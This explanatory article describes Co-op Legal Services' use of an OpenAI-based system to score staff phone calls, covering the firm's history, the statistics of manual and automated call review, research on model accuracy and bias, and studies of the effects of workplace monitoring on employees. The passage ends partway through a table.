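# Co-op Legal Services and its use of AI to monitor client calls

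## Co-op Legal Services and the checking of calls before AI

Co-op Legal Services is a law firm for clients in England and Wales. It deals mostly with wills and probate, the legal process of proving a will and dealing with a dead person's property. In October 2026 the Guardian published a whistleblower's complaint about how the firm monitors its phone calls. A system built on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, marks each conversation between staff and clients on more than 50 points and passes the results to managers. The whistleblower called this "oppressive and dystopian". The firm rejected that description and said the technology helped it keep standards consistent and support its staff (Rose, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, 2026).

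### The firm

The Co-operative Group, a member-owned business that also runs supermarkets and funeral homes, set up Co-op Legal Services in 2006. According to the Co-operative Group (2012), the firm in its early years took on certain personal injury claims, wrote wills, administered estates and advised on employment law.

Traditionally, only lawyers could own and manage a law firm. The Legal Services Act 2007 ended that rule by creating the alternative business structure. As Dyson explained in *SRA announces alternative business structures* (2012), such a business carries out "reserved" legal activities, which only authorised providers may do, but has owners or managers who are not lawyers. A supermarket group could now own a law firm and sell reserved services through it, which people in the trade called "Tesco law".

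The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced its first three such licences in March 2012, one for Co-op Legal Services and two for small high-street practices. The Co-op's licence covered litigation, conveyancing and probate, according to *SRA unveils its first three ABSs*, a report by the legal news site Legal Futures. Legal Futures has since counted it as the second of the three. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates the licence from 16 April 2012.

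Co-op Legal Services made a profit of £4.5m in 2011 and planned a large expansion, which Legal Futures reported under the headline *Co-op to recruit 3,000 staff*. Then its personal injury work collapsed. The Jackson reforms, which changed how claimants in England and Wales fund civil litigation, took effect in 2013, and that year the firm made an underlying loss of £9.1m on revenue of £33m. Legal Futures' *£22m loss for Co-operative Legal Services* reported that the loss came to £22m once the group had written down the value of the business. The Law Gazette, the solicitors' trade paper, reported that the firm cut its headcount from 560 to 342 in the first half of 2014, and quoted its managing director as admitting, "We grew too fast."

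Wills and probate held up during this period. In Legal Futures' *Personal injury to blame for Co-operative Legal Services losses*, the then managing director said that personal injury revenue had fallen by 64% in a year, but probate revenue had grown by 5% despite fewer deaths. The firm restricted its injury practice to serious cases and to customers of Co-op insurance. In April 2018 it bought Simplify Probate, the second-largest probate provider in the UK. The Law Gazette reported the company's claim that the purchase made it the largest. By the 2019 results, the Law Gazette was describing the original venture as over-ambitious and the narrower focus on probate and estate planning as a success.

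Growth after 2020 was much faster. Revenue rose from £37m in 2020 to £84m in 2024, and profit rose from £4m to £27m (Legal Futures, *Huge growth in income and profit at Co-op Legal Services*). The steepest rise came in 2023, when revenue went up by almost half (Co-operative Group, *Significant annual growth*, 2024). Figures for 2024 come from the Co-operative Group's *Co-op Legal Services achieves significant growth trajectory in 2024* (2025). The latest separate figures in the table below, for the first half of 2025, come from the notes to the Group's *Half-year Report* (2025).

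| Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | £33m | −£9.1m | Legal Futures |
| 2014 | £23m | −£5m | Law Gazette |
| 2018 | £34.9m | £2.3m | Law Gazette |
| 2019 | £40.1m | £6.1m | Law Gazette |
| 2020 | £37m | £4m | Legal Futures |
| 2022 | £46m | £8m | Co-operative Group |
| 2023 | £68m | £21m | Co-operative Group |
| 2024 | £84m | £27m | Co-operative Group |
| First half of 2024 | £42m | £14m | Co-operative Group |
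| First half of 2025 | £40m | £10m | Co-operative Group |

The profits for 2018 and 2019 are before tax, while most of the others are operating profits, so the column is useful for seeing the trend but not for exact comparison. 2020 was also a low year, which makes growth measured from then look stronger. Revenue roughly doubled in the five years from 2019.

Caoilionn Hurley, who runs the firm, told Legal Futures in 2022 that she wanted it to be a £100m business by 2027. Reaching that from revenue of £84m in 2024 would take growth of about 6% a year. Instead, revenue in the first half of 2025 was £2m lower than in the first half of 2024. A cyber attack in April 2025 forced the Co-op to shut down some of its systems, and the group says legal services would have grown without it. The accounts show that profit also fell because staff costs, by far the firm's largest expense, rose by £2m to £18m,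 or 45% of revenue.

The Co-operative Group (2026) reported growth in probate and estate planning for 2025, and revenue of £418m for Life Services, the division that combines legal work with funerals and insurance. In 2024 the legal arm brought in less than 1% of the group's revenue but an amount equal to about a fifth of its underlying operating profit, so it matters more to the group than its size suggests. *Co-op Group announces rise in half-year loss to £45m* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that the group made an underlying loss of £45m in the first half of 2026, up from £32m, and was carrying out a £200m efficiency plan that included job losses. The plan covers the entire group and is not evidence of why the legal arm in particular started scoring calls.

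The firm was also already using AI to handle cases. In its results for 2024, it reported a successful investment in AI for probate administration, which involves a great deal of correspondence and form-filling with banks, the tax authority and the probate registry. It said the investment let clients' cases finish sooner, and Legal Futures reported that the firm meant to extend the use of AI to other practice areas. In 2025 the legal arm spent £1.6m on technology, part of it on AI for processing cases. By contrast, the system that the whistleblower complained about assesses how staff talk to people.

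### A first call about probate

A probate case often begins with a phone call from someone whose relative or friend has recently died. The caller may be the executor (the person appointed in the will to carry it out) or, if there is no will, a relative. The adviser (here, any member of staff who speaks to clients by phone, legally qualified or not) has to find out whether there is a will, who the executors are, what the dead person owned and owed, whether there is a house, and whether the family is likely to quarrel.

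The answers determine how much help the caller needs, which is sometimes very little. Banks often release modest balances without a grant of probate, the court document that confirms an executor's authority. A house that a couple owned as joint tenants passes to the survivor outside the will. If the estate does need a grant, an executor can apply without a lawyer. Someone who prefers to pay for help can usually choose between help with the application alone and a considerably more expensive full service, in which the firm collects the assets, settles the debts and tax, and distributes what is left.

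So the first enquiry is also a possible sale, to someone who is grieving, probably has no experience of the process and can't easily judge what a fair answer would be. The firm counts new cases among its results, and in 2024 it opened 29% more estate planning cases. Conversations can also be designed to lead to purchases. In May 2025 the group offered its members free legal reviews, with £50 off any will they then took out.

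Both service and sales come up in the 2026 dispute. The firm's spokesman talked to Rose about empathy for clients at a difficult time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian story, the newspaper reported that the firm uses the scores partly to find ways for staff to sell more. These aims are compatible on many calls, but they conflict when the best advice is that the caller can manage alone, because an adviser who gives it serves the client well but sells nothing. Whoever writes the standards for the call has to decide how to score that conversation.

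### Checking calls by ear

Long before language models, call centres checked calls against set standards of service and compliance, a practice they call quality assurance. The phone system records the conversation. A reviewer, who may be a specialist or the adviser's own team leader, picks a recording, listens to it and fills in a scorecard listing the points on which the firm judges a call. Most points are pass or fail. The reviewer adds notes, and a manager later goes through the result with the adviser.

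A scorecard for probate enquiries might cover whether the adviser confirmed the caller's identity, gave the price clearly, asked if there was a will and acknowledged the bereavement. A missed disclosure or an incomplete identity check may fail the whole call, however well the rest went.

Some points take more judgment than others. Two reviewers will nearly always agree on whether the adviser gave a price, but they may well disagree on whether she sounded sympathetic. Inconsistent marking is a long-standing complaint in this line of work. Firms try to limit it through calibration, in which several reviewers score the same recording and discuss their differences until they apply the standard in roughly the same way.

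MaxContact, a company that sells call-scoring software, estimates that manually reviewing a call takes 30 minutes, including the scorecard and notes, and assumes one reviewer for every 25 advisers. It says the industry reviews around 5% of calls on average. That figure is common in sales material but deserves some suspicion, because MaxContact cites no survey for it and profits from making manual review look inadequate.

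MaxContact's other figures give a rough check on it. Its typical reviewer scores 50 calls a month. Spread over 25 advisers, that is two calls each. If an adviser takes 200 calls a month, the reviewer hears 1% of them. Reaching 5% would mean 250 calls and 125 hours of work, close to a full-time month with nothing else in it. The true rate must vary a lot with the length of calls and the size of the review team, but on these assumptions 5% is generous to the manual method. (The company is looser about the savings from its own product. It promises each reviewer about four days back a month, while its estimate of 133 days a year across four reviewers works out at fewer than three.)

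On the same assumptions, listening to all 5,000 calls that 25 advisers take each month, at 30 minutes a call, would take 2,500 hours, the work of about 17 full-time reviewers. This is why nobody used people to check every call.

The number of calls Co-op Legal Services checked before it used AI is not public, but the two sides agree that it checked only some of them. An anonymous member of staff quoted by Rose contrasted the new system with "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". The firm's spokesman said the efficiency of AI "over traditional methods" allowed the firm to review every conversation.

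### What a sample misses

An adviser might handle 200 calls in a month, four of which contain a serious fault, such as quoting the wrong price or telling an executor to pay out money before the debts are settled. A reviewer picks 10 of the calls at random, matching the 5% given in the sales material, and we can assume he recognises every serious fault he hears.

To find the chance that he hears none, follow the four faulty calls. The first escapes if it is among the 190 calls he doesn't play, which has a probability of 190/200. Given that, the second has 189 unplayed places left out of 199, and so on:

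190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 ≈ 0.81

The reviewer therefore has about a 19% chance each month of hearing any of the faulty calls, so in about four months out of five the review records no serious fault against the adviser. If the reviewer checks two calls a month, as MaxContact's workload implies, the chance of hearing a faulty call falls to 4%.

Listening to more calls raises the chance of catching a fault only slowly. The reviewer needs to hear 32 of an adviser's calls, which takes 16 hours, for an even chance of catching one fault. For a 95% chance, he needs to hear 105, more than half of her client calls that month.

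Small samples can also make good advisers look worse than they are. Suppose another adviser handles 90% of her calls to the required standard. If a manager checks 10 random calls each month, the adviser will score 80% or lower in about one month out of four by chance. If the manager reads those scores as a trend, he or she will coach the adviser to correct a decline that hasn't happened.

If the first adviser carries on at the same rate for a year, the reviewer has a 92% chance of catching at least one of her faulty calls. A sample gathered over that long may be enough to decide whether she needs training. But she will have had 48 faulty calls by then, and the reviewer will on average have heard two or three of them. About 45 other clients will have had bad advice, and nobody at the firm will know who they are. The strongest reason for checking every call is to find these clients.

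There are other safeguards. A firm that keeps its recordings can find the relevant one when a client complains, even if no reviewer scored it. Clients also leave ratings, and the firm's estate planning arm had 4.9 out of 5 on the review site Trustpilot in the results for 2024. Both safeguards depend on the client noticing that something went wrong. A widow who pays for a full service because nobody mentioned the cheaper one may still be happy with the adviser's manner and leave a five-star rating.

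### Searching for keywords

Keyword-based speech analytics, which call centres began to adopt in the 2000s, came after human listening and before language models. The software looks for phrases on a list, either by turning recordings into text or by searching the audio for the sounds of particular words. It might flag a call that contains "complaint" or "cancel", or one that lacks a compulsory statement. Many products also measure long silences and people talking over each other.

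The main benefit was that the human reviewer could choose better which calls to play. In the earlier example, four of an adviser's 200 calls were faulty. If a search flags 20 of the 200, including two of the faulty ones, a reviewer who plays 10 of the flagged calls has a 76% chance of hearing a fault, for the same five hours' work. Some objections to sampling therefore apply only to random sampling.

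However, the search could match only words, not their meaning. A caller who says "I'm not ringing to complain" triggers the complaint flag. An adviser can fail the test for a scripted sentence by explaining the fee clearly in her own words, or pass the test for sympathy by reciting "I'm sorry for your loss" in a bored voice. Errors in the transcript lead to more false matches and more missed ones.

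Worse, a list of phrases is least effective at catching the faults that matter most on a probate call. An adviser may be polite and say every compulsory phrase, yet never ask whether the house was in joint names, and so sell the family a service they didn't need. The two faulty calls that the search missed in the example could easily be of this sort. To catch them, a checker has to follow what the caller said about the estate and work out what the adviser should have asked next. Before language models, only a person could do this, and it took about half an hour per call.

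## How a language model scores a phone call

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. Given the transcript of a probate call and the question "Did the adviser find out whether the house was in joint names?", it can usually answer correctly whatever words the speakers used, which keyword software couldn't do. To score calls, the model answers a question like this for every point on the scorecard, on every call.

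### What is public about the Co-op's system

Only an outline of the Co-op's system is public, and it comes from the Guardian by way of other outlets. According to Rose, the newspaper describes the OpenAI system as "trained" to assess calls on more than 50 points. It marks each point as a pass or fail and gives the whole conversation a percentage, and managers use the results to analyse how employees perform. Bot Mutiny reports that the monitoring covers dozens of legal services staff and began a couple of months before the Guardian's report of 8 October 2026. The Co-op told the newspaper that the AI was solely a support tool and not a decision-maker.

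The firm has not published the version of the model, the name of any outside supplier, how much each point counts towards the percentage, or how often the marks are wrong. It is also unclear what "trained" means here. The process described below is typical of the industry, but the Co-op's system may differ at any step.

### From recording to transcript

Many phone systems record the adviser and the caller on separate channels, which makes it easy to tell who said what. If both voices share a channel, software has to tell them apart by sound, and a mistake here can do more damage than a misheard word. Suppose a widow says, "I'm sorry, I'm still all over the place." If the software attributes her sentence to the adviser, the transcript shows the adviser apologising to her.

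A speech recognition model turns the call's audio into text. This can happen after the call. A blog post on Finextra, a financial technology site, describes a system that processes recordings in batches, for example once a day.

Researchers judge transcripts by their word error rate. They count the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the speakers said. If an adviser says "The fee for that is sixteen hundred pounds plus VAT" and the transcript has "The fee for that is sixty hundred pounds plus that", two words out of ten are wrong and the rate is 20%. Both words matter for checking the fee.

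Real advice calls are hard to transcribe. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Whisper model on about five hours each of calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in the south-east. The word error rate was 33.6% at the charity and 22.2% at the housing association. On recordings of people with British and Irish accents reading aloud into a studio microphone, it was 3.6%. Accent explains only part of that gap, because the real calls also had poorer sound and unscripted speech. Some of the errors were harmless differences of style, such as "southeastern" for "south eastern". Further training on 47 hours of the charity's calls reduced the error rate there to 24.0%.

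Newer speech models make fewer errors. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 set-ups of current models on 2,919 recordings of 90 people asking short banking questions for NatWest. The average error rate was 6.0% on clean audio and 12.9% on a simulated telephone line. At the telephone rate, a ten-minute call at about 150 words a minute would contain nearly 200 errors.

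In ten of the 11 set-ups, error rates for the best and worst accent groups differed by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, averaged over all sound conditions. In the other, which fed the audio to the model in one-second pieces, the error rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. When the same model processed whole recordings, the Scottish rate fell to 11.4%, close to the others. A firm that scores calls after they end can avoid this particular failure by using whole recordings. However, *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which tracks speech models by release date, reports lasting gaps between mainstream American English and minority accents.

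Which words are mistranscribed matters as much as how many. In the NatWest recordings, Haq and colleagues found that some models turned "60" days into "sixteen" or "six", and that the phrase "last quarter" was correct in only 43% of transcriptions. A probate scorecard covers details of this kind, including prices, dates and names.

A language model can repair some of these mistakes from context, but it can also invent text. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools social workers use fill gaps left by silence or bad audio with plausible words that nobody said, and that some delete the recording within 30 days. An adviser who disputes a mark would need the recording of her call to prove what she said.

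### Marking the scorecard

Next, a program sends the language model a prompt, which is a block of text containing general instructions, the scorecard, the transcript and the required answer format. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work for Observe.AI, a seller of this kind of software, describe the output of such a system in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. The model answers yes or no to questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?", rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and writes coaching notes on what went well and what to improve.

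Developers often also have the model quote a passage from the transcript to support each mark. A text search can then confirm that the quotation is in the transcript, and a manager can find that moment in the recording.

Take an invented call. A man rings three weeks after his wife died. They owned their house as joint tenants, and she had £6,000 in a savings account. The adviser tells him that he probably doesn't need a grant of probate. Three points from an equally invented scorecard might come out like this:

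| Point on the scorecard | Passage quoted as evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the adviser state the fee, including VAT? | "If you'd like us to deal with the bank for you, that's £360 with VAT." | Pass |
| Did the adviser acknowledge the client's bereavement? | "I'm sorry, this is a lot to handle on your own." | Pass |
| Did the adviser offer an appointment for the full probate service? | "Honestly, I think you can do this yourself." | Fail |

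The fee is a matter of fact, so the main risk is a misheard number.

The point for acknowledging the bereavement is less certain. Suppose that when the man first mentioned his wife's death, the adviser replied, "Okay, and was there a will?", and her sympathetic sentence came only 11 minutes into the call. A human reviewer might well fail her. The scorecard doesn't specify when or how she has to acknowledge the death, so the score depends on how the model interprets the requirement. A transcript also omits tone of voice. OpenAI sells models that process audio directly, which might capture some of it, but whether the Co-op uses one is not public.

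The model correctly marked the adviser down on the sales point because she didn't offer the appointment, but she had given the man good advice that saved him money. The firm could reword the point as "Did the adviser recommend the service that fits the client's needs, or none if he needs none?" She would then pass, but scoring the call would require judging when an estate needs a grant, which is a harder question and partly a legal one. A more accurate model wouldn't help with the original wording, because it would mark down good advice more reliably.

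Once the model has marked every point, the program calculates a percentage. If all 50 points count equally, the adviser who failed only the sales point scores 98%. If that point carries five times the weight of each of the others, she scores 49 out of 54, or 91%. The weights matter so much to staff because two firms with identical scorecards and calls can reward quite different behaviour. Firms also have to decide how to treat points that don't apply, such as questions about the executors when there is no will.

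Finally, the scores go to a dashboard, where a manager can typically see each adviser's average, the points they fail most often, how their scores change over time and which calls need attention.

### Instructing and fine-tuning

A developer can adapt a model to score calls by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on transcripts labelled with the correct answers. This changes the model's internal numbers. The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and put the criteria in the prompt. People loosely call both methods training.

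*Towards Probing Contact Center Large Language Models* (2023) describes an example of fine-tuning, in which the open models Flan-T5 and Llama were trained further on transcripts of customer calls from online retail, logistics and other industries. The transcripts came with written tasks, such as summarising the call or finding the reason for it. Paid workers also wrote new questions about the calls.

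By 2026, a developer could have a language model score calls using written instructions alone. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) tested 22 models this way on real transcripts, and the best correctly answered 88% of yes-or-no questions about service quality.

The dates also make instruction the more likely meaning in the Co-op's case, though no public information settles the question. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The Co-op's monitoring seems to have begun around August. A newcomer could not have fine-tuned a model on that platform by then, but an established supplier could have, and there may be other ways to fine-tune one.

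Staff can challenge their marks more easily if the scoring criteria are written in a prompt than if the model has been fine-tuned on marked examples. A firm can show written criteria to its advisers and change them in an afternoon. A fine-tuned model reproduces the habits of whoever marked the examples, including any unfair ones, and staff can't read the standard it applies.

The underlying model will change before long. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. It advises customers to run the same requests through the old and new models before they switch, which for call scoring means marking a batch of old calls with both. Without that comparison, an adviser's average score could drop when the model changes even though her calls hadn't, and her manager might look for the cause in her work.

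### How often models agree with people

Laskar and colleagues, who work for the business phone company Dialpad, ran the test closest to ordinary call scoring. They asked the models 1,036 questions about service quality, drawn from 187 transcripts. They also asked 2,938 questions, drawn from 263 transcripts, about whether the adviser carried out a required step, such as verifying the caller's identity. The highest scores were 88.1% on quality and 87.5% on procedure. The three OpenAI models scored between 85% and 87% on both.

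These were fairly cheap models, of the sort a firm might run on every call, and stronger ones may do better. But the improvement may be limited, because 12 models from several developers scored within three points of one another on the quality questions. If the models alone caused the disagreement with the reference answers, their scores would probably vary more, so some of it probably comes from vague questions or debatable reference answers.

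Several models in the test also gave a probability with each answer. When three of the leading ones put it at 90% or more, they were right 91–96% of the time, so a firm could accept those marks and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. In a separate task, models had to pick the caller's intent from a list. Eight of the nine models built for such decisions recognised only 6–27% of the cases where no option fitted, while the strongest general models recognised more than 80%. A scorecard that includes "not applicable" therefore needs testing on cases where a point doesn't apply.

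Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested four older models, including GPT-4o, using 30 questions on 3,000 real transcripts, and reported somewhat lower accuracy of 79–83%. They balanced the set evenly between yes and no answers, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 50%.

The researchers were mainly interested in fairness, so they changed details that should make no difference, such as the adviser's name, and counted how often the mark flipped. Across 18 models, the average rate over all the changes ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. The model with the lowest rate, Claude 4 Sonnet, flipped only 1.3% of its marks when the researchers reran the same transcript unchanged, so chance explains little of its 5.4%. Swapping a name for one from another ethnic group flipped 6.0% of marks on average, and adding a few words typical of that group raised the figure to 9.7%.

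Adding notes from an adviser's earlier coaching to the prompt, such as "needs more empathy", had the largest effect, flipping 16.4% of marks. An instruction to be fair reduced the flips by a few points at best. A firm can avoid the problem with coaching notes by leaving an adviser's history out of the prompt. Names and turns of phrase are harder to remove because they are part of the conversation.

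### Judging empathy

The Co-op says it wants its clients to receive empathy, but even experts disagree about how to score it. Researchers therefore measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two scorers would reach by chance. If two people each pass nine calls in ten, they would agree on 82% of calls by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and perfect agreement.

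*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three experts, three language models and a larger group of crowdworkers rated the conversations on 21 aspects of empathy, using three published frameworks and one that the researchers introduced. The median agreement between pairs of experts, measured by kappa, was 0.58. It was 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main comparison, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers.

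So on the typical aspect, the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The median hides a lot of variation, though:

| What the raters judged | Experts with one another | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the other person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 |
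| Dismissing emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 |

The last row is the worrying one for a probate firm, because the model did worst on the calls a manager would most want to hear about, those in which an adviser brushed aside a client's grief. The experts' example of a dismissive reply was a remark that everybody wishes things were different. It sounds sympathetic, and some crowdworkers rated it as support.

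For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the support. On six of nine aspects, those ratings matched the crowdworkers' better than the experts'. The researchers suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both simply rated generously, which would make the match misleading. Still, a model that agrees with experts on empathy can be a poor guide to how a widower felt after the call.

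*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studied customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. A model and human markers agreed on the customer's mood in 87% of 500 cases, with a kappa of 0.82. In one disagreement, a customer wrote, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" (a kind of promotion). The model rated the mood as neutral based on the greeting, but people with experience of the work recognised mild frustration. A model could make the same mistake with grieving callers, who are often polite too.

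*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on 242 retail and telecoms conversations handled by AI voice agents. People and models gave similar scores for efficiency. The models' average scores for customer experience were about twice the human ones, while the human scores for safety in the telecoms conversations were three to six times the models'. On one measure in the retail set, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the human raters and GPT-5 gave lower ones. These are comparisons of averages, and the agents were machines, so the numbers don't carry over to probate advisers. But they show why a firm should check a model's accuracy on each criterion, since an overall figure can hide one on which the model is unreliable.

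### What errors do to a score

Suppose a model marks 50 points on each call and gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely in either direction. This is generous compared with the Dialpad test results.

On average, a call has 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 wrong marks. The chance that it has none is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. An adviser who takes 200 calls a month receives 10,000 marks, of which about 500 are wrong.

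One might hope that the wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. They don't, because a good call has many more passes to lose than fails. Take a call that deserves 90%, with 45 passes and 5 fails. The model keeps 95% of the passes and wrongly turns 5% of the fails into passes:

45 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.05 = 43 passes, or 86%

A call with a true score of 70% gets 68% on average by the same calculation. In general, the average score is 5 plus 0.9 times the true percentage, so errors pull scores towards 50%, and calls above 50% lose more points as their true score rises.

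Any one score also varies by chance. The call that deserves 90% will almost always score between 80% and 92%, so a manager can't infer much from a single score. Averaging over 200 such calls removes nearly all of this noise, typically giving a result within about 0.2 points of 86%, but the four-point bias remains however many calls the firm adds. If managers set a target of 88% because it was sensible under human marking, an adviser whose calls deserve 90% will miss it month after month.

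If the bias were the same for everyone, it would not change the ranking of advisers. But if the speech model makes more errors with one adviser's accent, the marking accuracy on her calls might be 90% instead of 95%. Her true score of 90% would then be measured as 82%, four points below the measured score of a colleague who does equally good work.

At 87% accuracy, which is close to what Dialpad measured, the average call has 6.5 wrong marks, and about one call in a thousand has none. A call that deserves 90% scores 80% on average, and one that deserves 70% scores 65%.

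Real errors tend to cluster, because one garbled passage can make several marks wrong at once. Clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but produces more calls with no errors and more with many. Errors can also be more likely in one direction than the other. A model that is too lenient on empathy, as the results on customer experience suggest it might be, would push scores up. To correct this bias, a firm needs to know the error rate in each direction, which it can only learn by having people mark a sample of the same calls without seeing the model's answers.

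### Rare faults and false flags

A percentage doesn't show which clients received bad advice, so the model also has to flag individual calls. Return to the adviser with four seriously faulty calls out of 200, and suppose the model looks for that fault with 95% accuracy:

- It flags 95% of the 4 faulty calls, or 3.8 on average.
- It also flags 5% of the 196 sound calls, or 9.8.
- Of the 13.6 flagged calls, 3.8 are really faulty, which is 28%.

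Nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the model is right 95% of the time, because calls without faults vastly outnumber faulty ones. Wrongly flagging a small share of them therefore produces many false flags. At 87% accuracy, only 12% of the flags would be right.

The flags are still useful. A flagged call is 14 times as likely to be faulty as a random one, and a reviewer who listens to every flagged call will find 3.8 of the four faults on average, compared with about 0.3 in a random sample of the same size. But a manager who counts flags without anyone checking the calls could easily discipline the wrong person. An adviser with no faulty calls would get ten flags a month and an adviser with four would get 13.6, and chance alone moves these counts by about three in either direction.

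A second model could recheck the flagged calls. If its mistakes were independent of the first model's, 88% of the calls that both flagged would be faulty. But if both use the same transcript and the software transcribed the price incorrectly, both will probably reach the same wrong answer. A person listening to the recording is the more important check. Whether a person is meaningfully involved in decisions about staff also matters under UK data protection law.

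That check can be slow. If the model flags something the adviser said, the reviewer can play the quoted passage. But many of the worst faults on a probate call are omissions, and the reviewer may have to go through the whole call to confirm that the adviser never asked a question. Singh and colleagues report that their human raters needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, in line with the half-hour that the software industry assumes.

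At that pace, a team of 25 advisers would generate 340 flags a month for a single kind of fault. Listening to the flagged calls would take 170 hours, a little more than one full-time job. With ten critical points on the scorecard and the same error rate on each, the model would flag 40% of calls that had no faults for at least one of them, and the firm would again have to choose which calls to hear.

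## What studies had found by 2026 about monitoring staff

Scoring every call gives managers more information, but it also changes an adviser's job. She used to know that a reviewer might hear a handful of her calls each month, and now she knows that software will mark them all. Supporters of monitoring expect this to improve her work, while critics expect it to make her more stressed. Researchers have studied both effects since the 1980s, mostly with monitoring technology simpler than a language model.

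### The panopticon debate

Britain had some 7,000 call centres in the late 1990s, with about 200,000 telephone staff, according to *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone* (Fernie and Metcalf, 1998). Fernie and Metcalf, of the London School of Economics, studied a bookmaker and three call centres: a government IT helpdesk, an office that collected parking fines and a newspaper's classified advertising department. Call centre software could show a supervisor in real time who was on a call and who was unavailable. At the helpdesk and the fines office, it also put the next call through as soon as an agent was free.

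Fernie and Metcalf compared this to the Panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in 1791. A guard in a central tower can see into every cell, and because the prisoners can't tell when he is looking, they behave as if he always is. Michel Foucault later used the design as a metaphor for modern forms of discipline. The researchers borrowed his words to say that the monitoring screen had "rendered perfect" the supervisor's power.

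Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, replied with a study of a telecommunications call centre they named Telcorp, where staff resisted management and joined a union despite the monitoring. Bain and Taylor thought the panopticon argument rested on technological determinism, the assumption that what a technology can do determines how people will use it and respond to it. They weren't defending the industry, and attributed the cheerful picture of teams "smiling down the phone" to its publicists. A doctoral thesis by Woodcock (2015) quotes their earlier description of call centre work as "an assembly-line in the head".

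Some of Fernie and Metcalf's own evidence supports the reply. They noted that disaffected agents would answer a call and say nothing until the caller hung up, or stay on the line afterwards so that nobody else could get through. Managers didn't always use the control they had. The fines office could measure each agent's output precisely, but it based its bonus entirely on team results and didn't show agents their colleagues' figures. The newspaper let its staff answer calls at their own pace.

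So the claim of perfect control was wrong, but the comparison with the Panopticon still helps to explain what call scoring changes. Bentham's design needs fewer guards because prisoners can't tell when they are being watched. Checking a random sample of calls works similarly, because advisers can't tell which calls the reviewer will play. Scoring every call removes that uncertainty. Advisers also couldn't get away with a silent call, since the transcript would be empty. They could still resist in other ways, such as by reciting phrases that earn a pass or joining a union.

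### Effects on stress, satisfaction and performance

There are plausible arguments for and against monitoring staff. In economists' agency theory, an employee can do less than she agreed to without losing pay because her employer can't see how hard she is working. Monitoring gives the employer more of that information and should raise performance. Psychologists often use Robert Karasek's 1979 theory that demanding work causes strain when people have little control over how they do it. Monitoring can both add pressure and reduce control. Staff may also take it as a sign that their employer distrusts them, and respond by putting in less effort.

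*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 63 studies. The studies covered 70 separate samples of people, some of which supplied data on several outcomes. In the table below, counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's norms, for instance by wasting its resources or humiliating colleagues.

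| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | Chance that the monitored worker has more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 44% |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 56% |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 55% |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship. The last column puts the correlation in plainer terms. If monitoring made no difference to stress, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one half the time. A correlation of 0.11 raises that to 56%, assuming the two groups are the same size and stress follows a bell curve in each.

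These effects are small, and most of the difference in stress between workers has nothing to do with monitoring. But employers who introduce monitoring usually apply it to everyone, so a small average effect can still matter across a workforce.

The result for performance is more awkward for employers, since better work is a main reason to monitor staff. Siegel and colleagues found no improvement, though they had predicted one, partly because of an earlier meta-analysis that did find it. Even the top of the interval, 0.03, would mean only a 52% chance that a monitored worker performs better than an unmonitored one.

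The averages conceal a lot of variation between studies. For stress, the researchers estimated that the true correlation varies around 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If it follows a bell curve, monitoring goes with lower stress in about a quarter of settings, and with a correlation of 0.29 or more in about a sixth. For performance, the settings divide almost evenly between those where monitoring goes with better work and those where it goes with worse. It therefore makes sense to ask what distinguishes them, and the researchers compared several kinds of study:

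| Studies | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In workplaces | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
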